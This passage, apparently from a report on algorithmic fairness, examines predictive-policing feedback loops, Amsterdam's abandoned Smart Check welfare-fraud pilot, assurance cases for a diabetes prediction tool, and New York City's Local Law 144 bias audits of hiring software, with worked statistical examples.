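Lending decisions change people's circumstances. Predictive policing can go wrong even if nobody's behaviour changes, because the police find more crime where they look for it.

In a hypothetical city, two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but by chance or because of past policing, the records list 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Each day the police follow a forecast and send all ten patrols to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, where each patrol finds one incident. After ten days the records list 160 incidents and 40, so the first neighbourhood's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%. The forecast looks increasingly accurate, and an auditor who checked it against the records would find nothing wrong.

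Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why police can return to the same areas whatever the true crime rate. They also considered residents' crime reports, which do not depend on where police patrol. In the example, if residents of each neighbourhood reported five incidents a day, the first neighbourhood's share after ten days would be 70% instead of 80%. This matches the paper's general finding that residents' reports weaken the loop but cannot remove it.

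Their remedy is to change the data that go into the system, which doesn't require access to its inner workings. For example, incident counts could be divided by the number of patrols. If nine patrols find nine incidents in one neighbourhood and one patrol finds one in the other, both neighbourhoods have one incident per patrol. This requires the police to visit both places. The simulations in *FairSense* also suggest that it is important to find more of the crime outside supposed hot spots.

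The loop can make racial inequality worse. According to *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that PredPol, a popular policing tool, would identify predominantly black neighbourhoods as crime hot spots. New arrests in those neighbourhoods become training data, which leads to still more policing there.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud check

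Amsterdam's Smart Check is one of the best-documented cases of a fairness result that did not last, because the city tested a corrected model on real people and let outsiders examine the results. The city began developing the algorithm in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistical analysis.

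Caseworkers already screened every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

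Amsterdam knew about earlier failures, including the national scandal over false fraud accusations. Its guide for its own developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), calls it a misconception that fairness is purely technical and warns that bias can enter at every stage of development. For Smart Check, the developers chose a type of model whose predictions people can explain. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and number of past addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age.

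The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The labels reflected caseworkers' judgement, which the city admitted was subjective. Also, over half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

### Consultation without a veto

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved the plan. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and the council's criticism led them to use fewer variables and drop some that could introduce bias, including age.

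After two more meetings, the council still objected to the project itself. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 970 of every 1,000 applicants Smart Check scored would be honest. The city could reply that caseworkers already looked at every application, but the council distrusted that process too.

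The city went ahead with Smart Check although the Participation Council had asked it to stop. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned for the pilot. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later cited Smart Check as an example of participation and praised the Participation Council's "valuable input", but did not mention its request to stop.

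### The bias and the correction

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
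| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the measures conflict. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but their flags were also more likely to be correct. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is the share of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged, while the false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged. If 10% of each of two groups are wrongly flagged, but 80% of the first group and 50% of the second are innocent, an innocent person's risk of being flagged is 12.5% in the first group and 20% in the second.

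By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, developers reweighted the training data, counting some cases more than others. Suppose that in the old files, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled as worth investigating, compared with 40 of 100 Western applicants. If each labelled non-Western case counts as about 0.83 of a case and each unlabelled one as 1.25, the labelled and unlabelled cases each total 50. Reversing the weights for Western applicants gives the same totals, so nationality is no longer correlated with the label in the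 weighted data.

The correction worked on the earlier applications. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants fairly on average.

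### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check over several months. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications with errors. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that people with children were at higher risk too, a disparity the city had not checked for.

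The team wanted about one more year to improve the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications without the model, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

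### What went wrong with the correction

Nobody has established why the bias reversed, but the excess of flags is easier to explain. A model trained on files in which over half of the cases are suspicious will overestimate the share of suspicious cases among ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher cut-off could have fixed this.

The new applicants may also have differed from the people in the old files in ways that affected the correction. Reweighting removes a link between nationality and the label in one set of records. If that link is weaker among new applicants, the same weights can overcorrect. Overcorrection would fit the reversal for nationality, but the developers had not adjusted for sex, so the reversal for women needs another explanation.

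The apparent reversal could also be due to chance. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a rate 22% higher for women. Two groups with the same underlying risk of being wrongly flagged would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, this would happen only about 3% of the time. The pilot was therefore large enough to justify serious concern, but perhaps too small to show that the bias had reversed.

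The case is strong evidence that a successful correction on old data does not prove a system will be fair in use. It is weaker evidence against statistical correction in general, because one city tried one method on a small dataset with unreliable labels. A better sample and a higher cut-off might have produced a better model, but the city ended the project before anyone could find out.

Consultation also had mixed results here. The Participation Council improved the list of variables, and its members say they had feared discrimination from the start. But the council could not have predicted which groups the model would wrongly flag, and its main objection would have remained even if the pilot had gone perfectly. The city treated that objection as advice on a project it had already decided to test. The people affected could not stop the system in Amsterdam, so the case provides little evidence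 about what happens when they have that power.

De Zwart thinks the whole idea was wrong, and asks why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping also meant keeping a biased human process. Both criticisms are reasonable. Ending the pilot protected people from a model that had failed its test, but it did not help the women whom caseworkers were already more likely to flag by mistake.

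### Who decides what to monitor

A defender of statistical measures could cite Amsterdam as a success. The city found the original bias by comparing mistaken flags across groups, and found the new bias by repeating the comparison. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. If regular statistical monitoring can catch a failure within 1,600 applications, a through-life approach may need nothing more.

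The objection is right about detection, since interviews with caseworkers would probably not have revealed a 22% difference in mistaken flags. But a statistical test covers only the groups and outcomes that someone has chosen. Amsterdam monitored nationality and sex but not parenthood, so it was journalists who found that gap. The city also had to choose between measures that gave opposite results. If it had judged the original model by the share of flags that were wrong, it would have seen a bias against Dutch applicants.

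Someone must also collect the evidence. An agency that investigates only flagged applications never learns how many errors it missed among the others, and if it retrains the model on those investigations, it risks the same kind of feedback loop as the police. Checking a random sample of unflagged applications would help with both problems, but it would mean investigating some people whom nobody suspects. Keeping caseworkers' decisions alongside the model's lets the agency compare the two. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would have left the city without this comparison, but according to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications.

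Groot Wassink had to decide whether to stop the pilot or allow another year. The decision depended on how much harm a mistaken investigation does, how likely the model was to improve, and how bad the existing process was, and no formula could have settled it. Burr and Leslie recommend setting thresholds for action early. Officials can also decide before launch which groups to compare, how many cases they need, and who has the authority to withdraw the system. A law that requires monitoring still leaves many of these choices to the deployer.

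Someone should also withdraw the claims made for a system when the evidence no longer supports them. The Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives Smart Check's status as "out of use" in the city's entry, *Researchworthiness*. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. The pilot cast doubt on the first claim and contradicted the second.

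## Can fairness across the lifecycle be documented and checked?

Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check still contains claims that the city's own pilot undermined. Readers need a way to trace such claims back to test results and check whether those results still hold. An assurance case provides this by linking each claim about a system, through narrower claims, to evidence that others can inspect and contest. If some of the evidence fails, readers can follow the links upwards to see which claims have lost their support.

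### From safety cases to fairness cases

Engineers in fields such as energy, transport and health have used safety cases for several decades to explain why a particular hazardous system is safe enough for its intended use. Following a list of rules may not establish this, because a rule written for older equipment can miss a hazard in a new design.

Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, or TEA, applies the same format to goals such as fairness and explainability. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York developed the method, along with a free online tool for drawing the argument as a diagram. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes three levels: a goal claim at the top, property claims that make it more specific, and evidence at the bottom. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy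 and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*, list four further elements, which a team assessing a diabetes tool might use as follows:

- Context sets out what the system is, who will use it and where. The claim might cover only adults at GP practices in one city.
- A strategy divides the argument into parts, such as one about patients and one about clinicians.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, for instance that recorded diagnoses are close to the truth.
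- A justification gives the team's reason for a choice, such as comparing missed cases instead of false alarms.

Teams can also start from a template. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes a fairness template that researchers developed with stakeholders in 2022. The template has four headings: bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact. Non-exclusion would cover people like the callers the helpline chatbot shut out.

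### One branch for a diabetes tool

Kaas and colleagues illustrate the method with the diabetes tool described earlier, which predicts hypertension (high blood pressure) within a set period, such as the next six months. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 type 2 diabetes records from primary care in Bradford, in northern England. They used the 20 variables that clinics had recorded most often as inputs, such as body mass index and blood cell counts. They filled in missing values with averages, trained four kinds of model, combined the predictions, and measured the result by accuracy and Cohen's kappa, the default measures in their software.

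The top claim is that the tool is fair. Kaas and colleagues narrow this to the claim that it does not discriminate against patients, and then to the claim that it does not discriminate against marginalised subgroups of patients. That is still too broad to test. One way to continue the branch is with five narrower claims:

| Claim about each subgroup | What the developers did | Evidence still needed |
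|---|---|---|
| The data represent its patients | Selected 42,000 of 476,000 records | The subgroup's share before and after selection |
| The inputs describe its patients well | Chose 20 common variables, consulted a clinician and filled gaps with averages | The share of missing values, and results with other ways of filling them |
| The tool's errors do not fall more heavily on it | Measured overall accuracy and kappa | Missed cases and false alarms, with margins of error |
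| Clinicians use the predictions fairly | Calculated how much each input matters, to help explain predictions | Pilot records of overrides and treatment |
| Someone will notice if results worsen | Nothing yet, as the tool was not in use | A responsible team, thresholds for action and regular checks |

The developers may have had a good reason for reducing the 476,000 records to 42,000. The original number is far larger than the number of people with type 2 diabetes in a city the size of Bradford, so they may have kept one record per patient or dropped incomplete ones. The case should give the reason, because selection can reduce a subgroup's share of the data. For example, if a subgroup accounts for 10% of the original records, and the developers keep only 5% of its records and about 9% of everyone else's, its share would fall to under 6%.

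Filling in missing values with averages can hide high-risk patients. If a patient's missing blood test would have been worrying, an average makes that patient look healthier. The tool would then fail to flag more high-risk patients in a subgroup with more missing values. The records may also miss some cases of hypertension, because they only show diagnosed cases. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may develop hypertension and still count as healthy, so the tool's failure to flag them would look like a correct prediction.

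The measures themselves are the most obvious weakness in the branch. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the accuracy, and pₑ is the accuracy that chance alone would produce, given how often the tool flags patients and how often they develop hypertension. A kappa of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance. These invented results show what the two measures can miss:

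| | Most patients | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Develop hypertension | 2,700 | 300 |
| Cases the tool misses | 540 (20%) | 120 (40%) |
| False alarms | 630 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Accuracy | 87% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.65 |

In the larger group, the tool flags 31% of patients and 30% develop hypertension, so pₑ is 0.31 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.70, or 0.576. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or 0.69. Accuracy is the same in both groups and kappa is nearly the same, but the tool misses cases twice as often in the subgroup. One would also expect many missed cases and few false alarms if averages made that subgroup look healthier than it is. The developers would therefore need to report missed cases and false alarms separately, and to report results by subgroup.

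They would also need enough patients. Suppose a subgroup makes up 1% of the 42,000 records and the developers set aside 30% of the records for testing. The test set would then include 126 patients from the subgroup, of whom about 38 might develop hypertension. If the tool missed 8 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 36%. The developers should therefore report that nobody yet knows how well the tool works for this subgroup.

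Kaas and colleagues give no results by subgroup, so their example cannot support the third claim in the branch. The tool may still be fair. The assurance case is useful here because its diagram shows the gap, which a sentence such as "we tested the model thoroughly" would have hidden.

Some of the missing evidence is easy to collect during the project. The Alan Turing Institute's guidance on fairness recommends a "dataset factsheet" that the team starts early and updates throughout. It records where the data came from, how the team processed them, and members' judgements about whether they are representative. A developer could collect the evidence for the first claim in an afternoon by noting each subgroup's share before and after selection, but might find it impossible to reconstruct two years later.

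### Fairness to clinicians

Kaas and colleagues also consider how the tool would affect the clinicians who use it. They cite concerns that a clinician who takes the blame for the tool's mistakes becomes a "liability sink", someone who absorbs responsibility for the failure of a whole system. Clinicians could also lose diagnostic skills by relying on the tool, or lose patients' trust because a computer appears to be checking their work.

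The extra work is easier to estimate. In the invented results above, the tool flags 2,980 of 10,000 patients. If a clinician needs ten minutes to follow up each flag, that adds almost 500 hours of work. Clinicians may also have to teach themselves how the tool works and watch for signs that it is getting worse, which could distract them from their patients.

A second branch of the case could claim that the tool does not burden clinicians unfairly. Kaas and colleagues accept that clinicians might monitor the tool, but they want the case to justify this, perhaps by showing that the hospital pays them for the work or relieves them of other duties. The case would also need evidence that clinicians can monitor the tool reliably. To show that clinicians are not blamed unfairly, it could include a written policy on who answers for which kind of mistake, agreed before launch with the hospital's lawyers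 and insurers. A statement that "the clinician remains responsible for all decisions" would be evidence against the claim.

The two branches can conflict. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of the subgroup's missed cases but would also produce more flags for the same staff to follow up. An assurance case cannot determine how much extra work is reasonable, but it can put the estimates of missed cases and staff hours in one document, so that the hospital has to decide openly.

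### Looking for evidence in one direction

A team that must show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review later found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it already assumed that the Nimrod was safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this kind of confirmation bias. She argues that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

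The same bias could easily enter a fairness case. In the diabetes example, the developers could truthfully cite a clinician's advice, an accuracy figure and an explanation of the model's inputs. Each item would fit under a claim, but none would show that the tool missed twice as many cases in one subgroup. A diagram can also make an argument look stronger than it is. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims all being true, and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only about 59% likely, but the diagram looks the same as it would if all five were certain.

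Independent challenge is the most promising remedy. The hospital could give someone outside the project the test data and ask them to find the subgroup for which the tool works worst. The developers could also write down in advance which result would make them abandon a claim. Kaas and colleagues want their cases to be open to challenge, and note that safety specialists already encourage this attitude in clinical work. TEA's online tool lets people comment on any element and publish a case for others to examine. But the team controls who can view, comment on and edit its case, so independent challenge is possible but not guaranteed.

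Current assurance practices make outside challenge unlikely. The Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results* covers people who work with digital twins, which are computer models that use data from a real system to represent it. Of the respondents, 68% did their assurance in-house, mostly without specialists, and only 6% used outside services. They concentrated on technical and economic performance and seldom addressed ethical questions. The researchers recruited through newsletters and social media, so the respondents may well have been more interested in assurance than their colleagues.

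### What developers do at present

An assurance case organises evidence that a team already has or intends to collect. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems, on projects in 23 countries, and found that many had little to organise. Their answers include these, with some people counted in more than one row:

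| Practice | People, of 26 |
|---|---|
| Left fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines | 16 |
| Treated fairness as a core value in such decisions | 4 |
| Did little or no evaluation of fairness | 12 |
| Used ordinary performance measures as a stand-in for fairness | 11 |
| Used explicit fairness measures | 3 |
| Had no official documentation of fairness requirements | 10 |

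Like the diabetes tool's developers, 11 people relied on ordinary performance measures. One interviewee thought a Covid-19 model with an accuracy above 80% was fair, and another had never heard of fairness in this context. Others knew a great deal about fairness. One, a data science manager, broke results down by gender, age and region, and recorded them in the software his team used to plan its work.

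The sample is too small to estimate how common any of this is. The interviewers also explained fairness to some participants, which may have made them sound better informed than they were. The reasons participants gave are still informative. One participant said there had been no trade-off involving fairness because nobody had made it a requirement. The data science manager said his team would put fairness off unless someone framed it as a product requirement. For such teams, the obstacle is that clients and managers don't tell them to work on fairness, and better documentation software will not change that. A hospital could change it by refusing to buy tools that come without results for each subgroup.

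### Does taking part change decisions?

The developers of TEA hope it will let more people help decide what fairness requires. Participation can reveal problems that a comparison of error rates would miss. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) describes how several Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro died after navigation software sent them through areas that militias controlled. A local driver could have identified this danger, which no measure of how evenly a system distributes its results would include.

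Valença and de Souza Santos compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews define fairness by how a system distributes its results, 39 discuss adjusting the algorithm, and 13 discuss involving people in some way. Of the 25 human-science articles, 11 propose involving the people a technology affects, and seven argue for refusing to build some technologies. Their selection rules probably exaggerate the contrast, because they specifically admitted human-science articles that criticise engineers' approaches.

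The comparison covers publications, so it cannot show how often developers consult anyone. The interviews suggest that consultation usually means something narrower than in the human sciences. Ten of the 26 practitioners involved stakeholders or experts when working out fairness requirements, but they mainly mentioned supervisors, clients and colleagues. A supervisor who approves a requirement has different reasons to speak up than a patient affected by the result.

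People can also attend design meetings without having any influence. Kaas and colleagues suggest that meeting transcripts or logs may be enough to support a claim that a suitably diverse team helped design the tool. Such records would show that people attended, but the important claim is that their views could affect the design. To support that claim, a team could list every objection, what it changed in response, and its reasons whenever it changed nothing. In Amsterdam, such a list would have had two entries for the Participation Council, one for the variables the city dropped and one for the council's request to stop, which the city refused.

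The format favours going ahead with a system because a case begins with the claim that the system is fair. Someone who thinks nobody should build it can say so only by commenting on somebody else's argument. One solution is to add an early claim that the system is preferable to the alternatives, including not building it, and to let affected people judge whether the evidence supports that claim. A hospital considering the diabetes tool might then have to compare it with measuring every diabetic patient's blood pressure more often.

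Little is known about how often participation changes decisions. In the diabetes project, a clinician advised on which variables to use, so a user had some effect on the model. Kaas and colleagues argue convincingly that patients and clinicians should be involved during planning, but they do not compare projects with and without this involvement.

### Cost and empty compliance

A complete case takes a lot of work. A hospital comparing six subgroups at each of the twelve lifecycle stages would have to plan 72 checks, and might have to repeat some of them after each model update. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* acknowledges that the method may need significant time and organisational capacity, and says teams can scale it to the project. In the survey of digital-twin practitioners, cost and lack of time were less common concerns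 than the need to see the method's value demonstrated and to train staff.

A small clinic could begin with the claims that would hurt patients most if they were wrong. For the diabetes tool, those are probably the claims about missing data and missed cases. A short case with real results for three subgroups would be more useful than a long one that covers every stage with policy documents. The clinic should state which claims it has not examined, or readers may mistake a short case for a complete one.

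Organisations under pressure to produce a case may write the document without changing the system. A client who only checks that a case exists would accept claims copied from a template, with whatever files were at hand attached as evidence. As a simple precaution, reviewers can pick a few claims at random and ask the team to reproduce the evidence from the original data. They can also check whether the team has ever weakened a claim or altered the system because of the case. If neither has happened in two years of maintaining it, either the first version was unusually good or nobody has been testing it.

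If cases were public, outsiders could compare them and spot empty ones more easily. But vendors have reasons to keep their data and methods private, and a team that publishes an unresolved problem may lose a sale to a competitor that did not look for any. Buyers could reduce this disadvantage by asking all vendors for results on the same subgroups.

### Tests of the method

Kaas and colleagues call their map of fairness considerations a proof of concept. It shows that a team can express a wide range of concerns as claims and link them to evidence. Kaas and colleagues do not test whether teams that write assurance cases build fairer systems, or even find more problems.

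Later projects have used the method without answering this question. Burr, Anderson and colleagues, in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins*, report on workshops where people from several sectors designed cases together, with goals such as explainability in health care and safety in infrastructure. In the accompanying survey, 48% of respondents thought a tool for building such cases would increase trust in their digital twins, 38% wanted to know more, and 14% saw no value in it. These answers are expectations about a tool, and people can come to trust a system more whether or not it deserves it.

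Keane and colleagues give the most detailed recent example. They are using TEA for a digital twin of part of UK airspace, in which researchers train and test AI air traffic controllers. Their goal claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. The project offers no evidence about fairness, because they leave ethics for a later, extended case. One of them, Christopher Burr, is also a leading developer of TEA. However, they handle unfinished work well. They say plainly that they do not yet claim the twin meets its goal, and they use the case to set out the evidence they need and the thresholds it must reach. A fairness team could do the same, because a bad result is harder to explain away once the team has published the threshold.

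TEA's developers have recognised the lack of testing. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance*, a working note that followed a meeting in April 2024, proposes studying whether the tool helps teams identify ethical hazards and whether people are willing to disclose the gaps they find. It also acknowledges that the tool still requires considerable expertise, which is a problem for a method that is supposed to include patients.

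The note suggests comparing teams that use the tool with teams that get help from an expert facilitator or a language model. Researchers could give every team the same amount of time and the same project, with planted faults such as a biased label or a subgroup lost during selection. Counting the faults each team found would show whether the method improves on a good checklist. To learn whether patients benefit, researchers would have to compare missed cases when the finished tools are used in clinics.

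## What laws and standards require to be tested, and when

Lawmakers can make teams work on fairness even when clients and managers do not ask for it, but they must decide what organisations have to examine, how often, and who checks the results. New York City requires a narrow test every year, while the European Union imposes broad duties that last as long as a system is in use.

### New York City's annual audit

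New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the arithmetic. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates

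impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

This is the disparate impact ratio, with the most successful group as the reference. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. None of them covers age or disability. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

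One of the rule's own examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It includes these figures:

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

Women as a whole are above the 0.80 benchmark, but Asian women are far below it. The employer could still keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

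Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's other example, the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.79, for Native American and Alaska Native women, who are under 1% of the applicants. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, which is a good reason for the exemption. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. But a group that is small every year may never get a reliable result.

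### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two firms score résumés with the same software, and applicants cannot see how either firm weights the score. The first firm gives the score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and references 20%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score and the interview 40% each, so it does not need one.

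The guidance also excludes software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Much of the work of Barcelona Activa's analysts is searching registered profiles for employers, which might therefore fall outside a law like New York's.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the law's effects a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates through these searches and follow-up emails. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

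An employer with no visible report might have no such tool, have decided that its tool was exempt, or have hidden the report on an obscure page, so the missing reports do not prove that anyone broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law does not cover. Their result is 5% of the employers they searched. Galdón-Clavell reports it as 5% of covered employers, but nobody knows how many of the searched employers the law covers.

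Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below the 0.80 benchmark. However, in interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Their lawyers may have weighed the penalty for a violation, $500 to $1,500 a day, against the risk that a published ratio of, say, 0.60 would become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

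### What the published audits contain

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found more low ratios, with at least one below 0.80 in 53% of the audits.

This result differs less from the earlier one than it seems, because Wright and colleagues counted ratios and Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. If nine in every 386 ratios were low and scattered at random, an audit with all 23 ratios would have about a 42% chance of containing at least one low ratio. An employer with a single low ratio among 23 may therefore have a problem with one group or bad luck with a small sample.

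Missing data makes the ratios harder to trust. In 83% of audits, the tool had assessed some people whose race or sex the auditor did not know, and the city forbids auditors to infer it (unlike Meta, which estimates race for its ads). Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom k were selected, and x further applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

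k / (n + x) and (k + x) / (n + x)

If a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the most selected group, the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.90. If 30 more applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15, depending on how many of them the tool selected. On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios that could be checked might really be below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that applicants who did not state their race resembled those who did, the figure was 28%.

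The rules also let employers pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, which can hide disparities. Suppose one firm selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each has a ratio of 0.60. Together they select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so both could publish a ratio of 1.00. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that auditors should calculate ratios for each position, and points out that the city's own example merges all the data.

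The median is also an unrealistic cut-off. If half of the men and half of the women score above it, the ratio in the audit is 1.00. But if an employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, they might be 16 men and 4 women.

When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use "test data", and the city sets no requirements for how to produce it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their tests provided no information about the tool. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) observe that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

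The yearly deadline has had mixed results. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, but could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some employers may have published no new report because they had stopped using their tools. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, which meets the deadline but doesn't show whether anything has changed.

The audit also does not address Narayanan's complaint that nobody checks whether hiring tools work. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, any screening device is judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

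### Official reviews of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75% of test complaint calls went to the wrong place. Null compliance also affected the regulator, because the city struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

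An IT company's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, cites the review's finding that the city had received two complaints in two years. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, since applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know about.

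Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement. The agency now has more money and staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. The results above therefore describe a weakly enforced law, and stricter enforcement could increase the number of audits without changing what they measure.

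### The federal law behind the audit

Local Law 144 sets no limit on disparities, so anyone who wants to act on a bad result usually has to rely on disparate impact law. People can use that law to challenge a practice that excludes one group more often than others, even if nobody intended the exclusion, unless the employer can show that the job requires the practice.

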